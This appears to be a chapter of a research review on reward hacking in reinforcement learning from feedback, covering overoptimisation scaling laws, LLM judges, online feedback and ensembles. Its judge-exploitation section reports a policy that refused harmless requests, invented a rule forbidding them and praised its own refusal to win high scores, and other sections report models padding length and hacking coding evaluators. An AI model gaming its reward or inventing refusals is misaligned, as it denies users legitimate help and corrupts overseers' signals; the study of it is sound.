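The other main warning the agenda cites is more theoretical. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagined a house robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. If any kind of error is possible, the robot can't know whether the shower reward is false or the reward for baking cakes is. For every world that fits its observations, there is another with the same observed rewards but reversed true rewards. The researchers proved that every agent therefore does badly in some possible world. They found that richer data, including information about a situation that the agent can get without being in it, could sometimes solve the problem.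 The agenda's case for off-policy feedback builds on this work.

By November 2018, researchers had observed agents exploiting frozen reward models in a few Atari games. They had also seen agents exploit badly written reward functions. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent circled and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Leike and colleagues were reporting these results, so they don't count as predictions. They could not yet know whether exploitation would persist with larger models and harder tasks, and they described both the severity of the challenges and the chances of overcoming them as open questions.

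The agenda also presents its remedies cautiously, as directions to explore. The exception is online feedback, which a later section on establishing trust in agents describes as already successful against reward hacking. That success came from the Atari experiments, in which most of the feedback was synthetic. For the other four remedies, the agenda cites theoretical arguments or work on related problems, but no experiment in which the remedy stopped a policy from exploiting a learned reward model.

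### Claims to be tested

1. A policy that trains against a frozen reward model can learn to exploit its errors. The open part of this claim is whether it holds beyond Atari, for larger models and harder tasks.
2. Policies may find adversarial inputs that trick the reward model into giving a high score.
3. More capable policies may misbehave in more surprising ways, or may be better aligned. Experiments can show which effect is stronger in a given setting.
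4. Improving the reward model can in principle solve gaming. Whether developers can improve it enough, with feedback they can afford, is the agenda's main open question.
5. Online feedback allows people to correct exploits as they appear. Exploitation that persists despite regular updates would count against this.
6. Adversarial training can find weaknesses in the reward model so that people can correct them, though perhaps at too high a cost in feedback.
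7. Off-policy feedback, model-based reinforcement learning and side-constraints can help to prevent reward hacking.
8. Uncertainty estimates, for example from ensembles, can help an agent to act cautiously where the reward model is unreliable. The agenda does not list them as a remedy for reward hacking.
9. Tampering may or may not become a practical problem, depending on software design. Tampering that succeeds without any software flaw, for instance through the people who give feedback, would show that this condition is too narrow.

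## Did language models exploit reward models, and how does the damage grow?

When Leike and colleagues wrote the agenda, researchers had seen agents exploit learned rewards mainly in games. Researchers later used reward modeling mainly for language models, which let them test the agenda's central claim on harder tasks and with larger networks. Language models trained against frozen reward models exploited them too. In many experiments, their responses improved at first and then got worse, while the reward model's score kept rising.

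### Summaries that people liked less

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model to labellers' comparisons and kept it frozen while training each policy.

To find out how far such training could go, they trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model. Each policy had a different penalty on its KL divergence from the starting model, so some moved much further from it than others. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with those the posts' own authors had written.

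Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains, but the labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. Researchers call this overoptimisation, which means training past the point where true quality starts to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising.

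The project's later reward models did well in ordinary tests. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the reward model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. The overoptimisation test used an earlier version, so these figures don't describe the model that the policies exploited. Still, people judged the results of that test, unlike those of most of the Atari experiments.

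### A gold reward model in place of people

Human judgements are expensive, and tracing the whole curve for many reward models would take a great many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised responses against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

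Experiments optimised language model outputs against reward models in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, while best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from the unchanged policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and the KL divergence from ordinary sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gold reward, with the starting policy's average set to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their results:

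- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly optimisation improves the responses, and β how quickly the damage builds up. Take α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula:

| d | Gain (αd) | Damage (βd²) | Gold reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
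| 12 | 12 | 14.4 | −2.4 |

The gold reward peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10, beyond which the responses are worse than without optimisation. These coefficients only illustrate the curve's shape, since reaching d = 5 with best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. In the researchers' largest experiment, d was a little over 3.

In the reinforcement learning formula, damage grows more slowly than the square of the distance d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. The formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope approaches infinity.

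Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying different forms on their data, so a good fit was partly expected. However, they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so the curves do not allow a direct comparison between the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against the small reward model's score.

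#### Why quality falls

Random error in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting high scores then partly selects for positive noise, but each extra point of score still brings half a point of quality on average, so more optimisation never makes the responses worse.

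Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to responses that differed from the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. This is the distributional shift that the agenda described.

#### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models led to higher gold rewards. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every reward model size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. A larger reward model therefore reduced the damage without changing the initial rate of improvement.

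Training on more comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

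Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to overoptimise sooner, but policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the predicted and gold rewards was also nearly the same. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from training. They tested only these two sizes and listed this as a limitation.

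### Length, tone and formatting

A falling gold reward shows that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't show how the policy is exploiting the reward model. The best-documented exploit is excess length. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to edit summaries to improve them. When the edits also made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A policy could therefore score higher by keeping words that a good editor would cut.

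Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined three RLHF settings and found that longer responses accounted for most of the increase in reward. Replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF, which suggests that the evaluations used to measure it also favoured length.

Reward models also respond to tone. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), plain statements scored highest, averaging 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with expressions of certainty and −1.86 for statements with expressions of doubt. The human annotators who produced the preference data had also given lower ratings to expressions of doubt, so a reward model that copied them more accurately would keep this bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared responses that stated a numerical confidence, and every reward model tested favoured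 high confidence.

Wang and colleagues list formatting among the exploitable features, but the evidence for formatting is weaker. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered one feature of a response at a time and compared reward models' preferences with people's. The mismatch was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but about 15% for structured layout. People like structure too, so a policy that adds more of it may partly be giving people what they want.

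### Do more capable policies exploit more?

The agenda left open whether greater capability would make exploitation worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with nine flawed reward functions in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies of different sizes on each flawed reward, then measured their performance on the intended reward. The intended reward fell as policies grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain policy size.

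In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled a car joining a highway. The goal was a short average journey time, but the reward was for high average speed. Smaller policies let the car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger policies stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway kept their speed but the stopped car never finished its journey. A developer who had tested only smaller policies would have had little warning of this behavior.

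Pan and colleagues wrote these reward functions by hand, so their results show how capability affects the exploitation of a fixed flaw, not how easily policies find errors in a learned reward model. In some cases, whether a policy failed also depends on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, larger policies reduced the patient's medical risk more but used more insulin, which was a failure only because the researchers had taken the patient's costs as the true reward.

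Newer results disagree with one another:

- *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a 2026 framework for measuring how alignment changes with scale, cites work in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion.
- *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models on coding tasks with an exploitable evaluator. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with a hack rate of 8%, while three families of base models with 7 to 8 billion reached 45% to 50%.
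- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models that work with images and text. In the best combination of reward and data, a model with 32 billion parameters still had a rate of 11.9%.
- *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) used a deliberately hackable reward and counted responses containing the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited it sooner, but both kinds ended near the maximum.
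- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave identical tasks to two sibling models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had undergone additional reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3.

The disagreement may arise partly because greater capability makes it easier for a policy both to find exploits and to do the task properly. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found evidence that the second effect matters. They trained a small model on mathematics problems and used language models to judge whether its answers were correct. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems where they had planted exploits in the starting policy, and in none of the runs on easy problems.

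Lyu and colleagues' training method compares eight responses to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard problem, an exploit may be the only response to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. The exploit gains little on an easy problem, where several correct answers earn the same reward. More problems would be easy for a more capable policy, but they trained policies of only one size, so they did not test this directly.

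### Language models as judges

By 2026, developers often used a language model as the judge in training, instead of a reward model that outputs only a number. The judge reads a response and writes a score, or reads two responses and names the better one. Some judges write out their reasoning first.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with language-model judges. The gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its scores, then trained three policies against these judges.

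When the judges gave scores without reasoning, most policies eventually received the full 9 points from the judge they trained against. By the gold judge's scores, all of them ended in severe reward hacking. Larger judges generally delayed the decline in the gold score and raised its peak, much as larger reward models had in 2022.

Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also scored higher with the gold judge, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that one policy was exploiting that judge. The policy, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had learned to earn high scores by refusing harmless requests, inventing a rule that forbade them and praising its own refusal. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this trick did not help. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy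 beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

This confirms the agenda's suggestion that policies might learn to produce adversarial inputs. Gao and colleagues had considered their own models too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once policies could.

#### Accuracy is a poor guide

Later results suggest that testing a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses may not show how well it withstands optimisation, so developers may not be able to choose a safe one this way. Gao and colleagues had earlier found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on test data withstand optimisation equally well.

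In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. On a fixed set of stories, smaller judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly. But policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight comparisons. Similarly, a version of one reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

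One policy trained against a reasoning judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501. With a gap that large, the policy at its peak would be expected to beat its later version about 85% of the time. Larger policies also declined earlier under these judges. A policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at around training step 130, and one with 4 billion at around step 320. Under judges that answered directly, larger policies earned higher gold ratings.

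Reasoning judges thus did badly for Raychev and colleagues but appeared to do well for Liu and colleagues. How the judges were trained may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues first taught theirs to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When they skipped this step and rewarded the judges only for correct marks, as Raychev and colleagues did, their policies also ended in ordinary reward hacking.

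Lyu and colleagues found a measure that predicts exploitation better than accuracy. It multiplies how often the starting policy produces an exploit by how often the judge accepts it. If 2% of 256 responses per training step contain a trick and the judge accepts half of them, the policy is rewarded for the trick about 2.6 times per step. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the exploit that scored highest on this measure was the first to take over. The policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

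The experiment predicts which loophole a policy will use first, but not how often policies discover loopholes unaided, because the exploits were planted. Without planting, the starting policy almost never produced responses that used these exploits, and three control runs of 300 steps showed no exploitation.

### Do the 2022 formulas still fit?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold reward. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation.

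Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offered an explanation for the rising part of the curve. If the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n responses is better than average by roughly σ√(2 log n). Selecting it produces a KL divergence of about log n, so the gain grows with d, the square root of the KL divergence.

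This assumes that someone can recognise the best response, and a reward model can do so only as far as its data allow. M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses. Aouad and colleagues proved that in their model the gain can never exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit.

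They tested the effect of the amount of data using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew approximately as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the peak by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a formula using the logarithm without the square root fitted almost equally well.

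The rise is therefore well supported and now has a theoretical explanation, but the formulas for the fall have less support. Aouad and colleagues' limit allows quality to level off and doesn't predict how steeply it drops, and their experiments selected or reweighted responses rather than training a policy. Liu and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with non-reasoning judges but fitted no formula to it. With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising while the responses became useless, which the 2022 formulas cannot describe.

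### A gold reward model is not a person

Most of these experiments measure disagreement between two models, which might not match what people would think of the responses. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work. If the gold model and the smaller model both score long answers too highly, both will reward padding, and the experiment will understate the damage. The experiment could also overstate the damage, because the gold model may itself be unreliable on the strange responses that heavy optimisation produces and might give low scores to some that people would like.

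*Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues in reply that a fixed bias in a judge shifts its whole curve up or down by a constant. If a judge marks everything half a point too high, quality still appears to peak at the same moment, and the bias can't make the gold score fall while the other score rises. But the argument covers only biases that stay the same as the responses change, and Raychev and colleagues cautioned that their gold judge's preferences might change with its inputs.

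Better evidence comes from checks against people. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated summaries as getting better and then worse, so the basic pattern does not depend on a gold model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three leading models from different companies and counted a criterion as met only when all three agreed. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, each model's agreement with human graders in medicine and science was between 79.4 and 81.3, about the same as human graders' agreement with one another.

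A falling gold score is therefore more trustworthy than a rising one, because a rising score may only mean that the policy has learned to fool both judges. Even without obvious deception, another judge may not share the gold judge's preferences. Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare some of their best stories, and it chose those from the policies with higher gold ratings in only 42 of 80 cases.

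## Does updating the reward model during training prevent exploitation?

Most of the language models described so far were trained against frozen reward models, which could not learn from the exploits that emerged. Online feedback, which updates the reward model during training, was the agenda's best-supported remedy, because exploitation in the Atari experiments had persisted only against frozen reward models. Researchers have since tried several forms of online feedback on language models. It usually reduced exploitation, but some remained, and in one early case the people giving the feedback rewarded the exploitation.

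### What a correction requires

Online feedback can correct an exploit once the policy uses it often enough for examples to reach the annotators. They rate it lower, and developers refit the reward model to the old and new comparisons. This works only if annotators recognise the exploit, their labels arrive faster than the policy finds new exploits, and the refitted reward model has no new errors that the policy can exploit.

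Refitting the reward model can introduce new errors because a comparison only constrains the difference between two scores. Suppose the reward model gives a trick 5 points and an honest response 3, but annotators prefer the honest response. Training can lower the trick's score to 2 or raise the honest response's score to 6, and both changes fit the comparison equally well. But raising the honest response's score may also raise the scores of other responses that the network treats as similar, including bad ones.

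Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, designed a method that learns a correction to a handwritten reward function. An annotator repeatedly compares the current policy's behaviour with that of a trusted but imperfect reference policy, and the method learns the correction from these comparisons. A training penalty discourages changes to the reward for behaviour that the annotator preferred, and for pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly, so the correction tends to lower the reward for the exploit. On the flawed reward functions that Pan and colleagues had built, such as the one for highway traffic, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The annotator was synthetic, so the experiments do not show whether people would have noticed the exploits.

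### Summaries that pleased the labellers

OpenAI researchers tried online feedback on language models within a year of the agenda. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles. Labellers picked the best of four responses.

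In the offline runs, all the labels were for responses from the original language model. In the online runs, new labels for the current policy's responses were added during training, and the reward model was retrained 19 times after its initial training. Three-quarters of the labels collected after the initial batch came in the first half of the run, so fewer new labels would have been collected after an exploit that emerged late.

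Online feedback made no clear difference on the style tasks. With 5,000 labels each, the offline policy won 50% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 48% for descriptiveness. On summaries, the online policy did better. Its win rate over the offline policy on Reddit posts is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in the results table. The table below shows how often labellers preferred the online policy trained with 60,000 labels. Each figure covers 1,024 texts, with three labellers voting on each.

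| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Offline policy, 60,000 labels | 64% | 65% |
| Online policy, 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Summary written by a person | 96% | 84% |

The second row is a reason for caution about the first. On Reddit posts, doubling the number of labels seemed to make the policy worse by almost as much as online feedback seemed to make it better. Ziegler and colleagues noted that training runs varied considerably and that repeating them with human labellers was expensive.

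The policy in the last row had a different problem. It had become what the researchers called a "smart copier", copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, though it learned to skip openings such as greetings. Copying kept the summaries truthful. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained on summaries written by people. But accuracy did not explain why labellers so strongly preferred copied sentences to the human-written summaries. Labellers had been told to penalise inaccuracy but had no instructions about copying, and the researchers suspected that some looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy.

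More feedback from the same labellers could not correct this behaviour, because they were rewarding it. Online training also made the problem harder to catch, because labels had to come back quickly and a careless labeller's judgements could enter the training data before quality checks identified that person. When choosing the best of four responses, two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40% of the time.

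In another run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the bug turned those low ratings into high rewards, so the policy soon wrote nothing else. The labellers could see what was happening but had no way to stop the run. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

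Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches would be more practical. Developers would gather labels, train a reward model, freeze it while the policy trained, and repeat the process with responses from the new policy.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Anthropic used a process of this kind to train a 52-billion-parameter assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) first measured how far a policy could exploit a frozen reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models scored the policy similarly until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust.

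The researchers thought the cause was a lack of data on high-scoring responses. So about once a week, they had crowdworkers talk to their newest policies and compare the responses. They added these comparisons to the existing data, trained new reward models, and trained new policies against those models. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the data diverse.

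Bai and colleagues tested whether the benefit came simply from having more data. They trained two policies for helpfulness with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only the original data, and the other used equal parts of original data, data on best-of-n responses, and data from the weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that the choice of responses to compare matters, since the amount of data was equal and people judged the results. However, the evidence comes from one pair of runs, and the comparison measured how good the policies were rather than how much they still exploited their reward models. Crowdworkers' ratings of the online policies still did not match what the reward models predicted.

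The comparisons also became harder to learn from. The final reward model predicted people's choices correctly 74% of the time on the original data, 70% on best-of-n responses and 67% on responses from the online policies. As policies improve, their responses differ in subtler ways, so a reward model has to be more precise when the policy is optimising hardest against it.

Some exploits persisted because of the question crowdworkers were asked. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. To collect data on harmful requests, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two responses. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but little about what makes a reply excellent, and a flat refusal was enough for a very high score. Collecting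 more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped much. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response instead.

### Four rounds against a gold reward model

The most direct test of repeated updates is by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people, which let them track overoptimisation through four rounds of training. In each round:

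1. The latest policy, with 410 million parameters, wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model labelled the better response.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model on the labels. It had 70 million parameters in most experiments and 160 million in others.
4. A policy trained against this reward model for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, both reward models scored its responses to 2,000 new instructions.

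The researchers ran nearly every design with eight random seeds, and one design with four. They set the KL penalty to 0.0001, far below the 0.03 and 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues had used for summaries, so policies could move very far from their starting point.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at high KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, but most designs gained little after the third.

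#### Which comparisons to keep

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing data for the reward model: pooling the comparisons from all rounds, using only those from the latest round, and drawing an equal share from each round while keeping the total at 1,000. Pooling worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

Part of this advantage probably came from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the others, and Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation even without updates. But the two designs that kept the total at 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse of the first round, so comparing newer policies' responses helped even without more data. Collecting 4,000 comparisons from the original policy alone would have shown how much of the improvement came from updating and how much from quantity,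 but none of the designs did this.

Combining the reward models from different rounds worked less well than combining the data from those rounds. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores from every round's model did no better than using the latest model alone.

#### Whether to start again

The researchers also varied the policy that each round started from. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When they instead continued with the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attributed this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which left later training with little to learn from. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement but could not fix the runs with the worst overoptimisation.

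Leike and colleagues suggested that further training can sometimes repair a damaged policy if the reward model is intact. In this experiment, the reward model often improved too late for that to work. Restarting the policy avoids this problem but discards any useful behaviour it had learned.

#### What remained

Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every design. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of the two reward models' scores, because averages can hide errors on the few responses with extreme scores. In all four rounds, the mismatch grew again at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first. Updating the reward model moved the point at which it became unreliable, but a policy could still pass that point if it trained long enough.

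The models were small, and the labels came from a gold model, which avoided the fatigue and shortcuts of human labelers. Even so, four rounds of one run took about 35 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, and scoring the results took another 18 hours.

### Corrections that hold only for the current policy

An updated reward model may be accurate only for what the current policy tends to do. This may be why, in the running-robot task of McKinney and colleagues, new agents did worse when the original agent had trained for longer. After longer training, the comparisons included little of the transition from bad running to good, which a new agent has to go through.

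McKinney and colleagues argued that if a reward model cannot train a new agent, the method has not really learned a reward function. It has trained one policy, with the reward model as a temporary aid. That may be enough for a developer who only wants that policy, but it is a problem for one who later wants to train a more capable agent with the same reward model. The agenda saw this kind of reuse as an advantage of separating the reward model from the agent. The problem also suggests another reason pooling worked well for Wolf and colleagues: each new policy restarted from the original model, and the pooled data still covered the responses that such a policy gives early in training.

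Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argued that repeatedly updating the reward model can make exploitation worse. Ordinary training optimizes the policy as if the reward model were fixed, although the policy's responses will become the next round's training data. The policy therefore learns to produce responses that the current reward model scores too highly. Retraining the reward model on those responses can then reinforce the errors that the policy exploited. The researchers called the resulting decline "alignment collapse".

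One demonstration used a simulation where the true value of an action peaked at a single point. The reward model was a small network that learned only from the 50 most recent samples. Under ordinary retraining, the policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. This drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true values, and a larger network improved the results substantially.

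Their remedy is to reward the policy for anticipating corrections. In its simplest form, the policy maximises

r − γ(r − U)s

where r is the reward model's score for a response, U is the response's true value, s measures how strongly training on that response would change its own score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a trick scores 8 but is worth 3, while an honest response scores 6 and is worth 6. With s = 1 and γ = 0.5, the trick's reward falls to 5.5 and the honest response keeps its 6, so the policy now prefers honesty.

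Developers do not know the true value U, so Gauthier and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the error from how scores changed between the last two reward models. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model for 500 rounds, choosing the best of eight responses each time, and had another language model compare the results on 817 questions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat ordinary retraining in 63% of comparisons, and the version without access won 55%. Nearly half of the comparisons for the version without access were ties. These results show that the correction helped, but not that ordinary retraining had made the language model worse than before.

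### Updates without new human labels

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers have tried to update the reward model without collecting more. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes correcting for distributional shift with no new responses or labels. This can make better use of existing comparisons, but the reward model cannot learn that people dislike a trick if those comparisons include nothing like it.

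In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), Huang, Xia and colleagues updated the reward model at every training step. The policy generated several responses to each prompt, and they treated the response that the reward model scored highest as better than the one it scored lowest. The reward model also received the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing a response. On Reddit summaries, the method raised the win rate from about 75% to 82%. It also raised the reward model's accuracy on a separate set of comparisons from 72% to 77–79%.

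The hidden states seem to have been essential. When Huang and colleagues left them out and updated only the last layer of the reward model, the win rate on summaries fell to 67%, although results on dialogue improved slightly. If the highest-scoring response exploits the reward model, an update on self-made labels treats that response as the better one and reinforces the error. Wang and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that purely self-generated rewards often fail and that outside human preferences remain necessary. They also warn that a policy and a reward model that adapt to each other may produce a form of hacking that is harder to see.

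#### A language model that looks for exploits

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) kept the reward model fixed and used a language model to detect exploits. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for clinical counselling and for creative writing. Every five training steps, the detecting model read 32 responses with their scores and looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favour. It could add one penalty at a time to a list. Another model checked every response against the list, and each match subtracted half a point from the response's score.

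Without penalties, the policy developed some obvious habits. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept climbing. Penalties raised the peak on both benchmarks and made the later decline much smaller:

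| Training reward | Counselling, peak | Counselling, final | Writing, peak | Writing, final |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The corrections worked with a delay, as they had in Atari. Even with other penalties in use, "Okay" spread in the same way until a penalty that explicitly covered it was added. Rarer habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end.

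Baldo and colleagues also tried the agenda's original remedy, retraining the reward model on the exploits they had found. The policy still hacked the retrained model, and adding penalties again gave better results. Correcting known exploits was not enough because the policy could find others once training resumed.

### How far the Atari result carried over

Leike and colleagues presented online feedback as a success against reward hacking in Atari games. For language models, the evidence supports the weaker claim that new comparisons of the policy's current responses make a reward model harder to exploit, so training can continue longer before quality falls.

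The frequency of updates may explain part of the difference. The Atari system updated its reward model about 500 times in a run, whereas Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs 20 times and Wolf and colleagues four. A policy that trains for thousands of steps between updates has more time to develop an exploit and lose the behaviors it would need to recover. None of the language-model experiments combined hundreds of updates, fresh human labels and an independent measure of quality, so much more frequent feedback might still work better.

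However, more frequent updates would not have stopped the copied summaries. In the Atari experiments, the annotator was usually a program that read the true score, so it could not mistake a trick for good play. Human labellers can make that mistake, and if a policy learns to mislead them, every update to the reward model reinforces that behaviour.

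## Do ensembles of reward models prevent exploitation?

Online feedback can correct an exploit only after the policy has started to use it. Uncertainty estimates might help earlier by steering the policy away from responses whose scores are unreliable. Researchers usually estimate this uncertainty by measuring how much the reward models in an ensemble disagree.

Leike and colleagues wanted to use uncertainty estimates to decide what to ask the user and when the agent should act cautiously. They did not list these estimates as a remedy for reward hacking, but caution is directly relevant to it. If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, a response that one model overrates will often get lower scores from the others. Reducing the reward when the scores differ then leaves the policy with less to gain from exploiting one model's mistake.

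### Choosing what to ask people

Suppose a reward model predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer the first of two summaries. If people are evenly split because the summaries are equally good, another label improves the model little. But if the model lacks relevant data, a label could improve it a lot. Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of data epistemic.

A single reward model outputs 50% in both cases, but an ensemble can distinguish them. If every member predicts 50%, people probably disagree about the summaries. If one member predicts 90% and another 10%, the average is still 50%, but at least one member is wrong and a label would help correct it.

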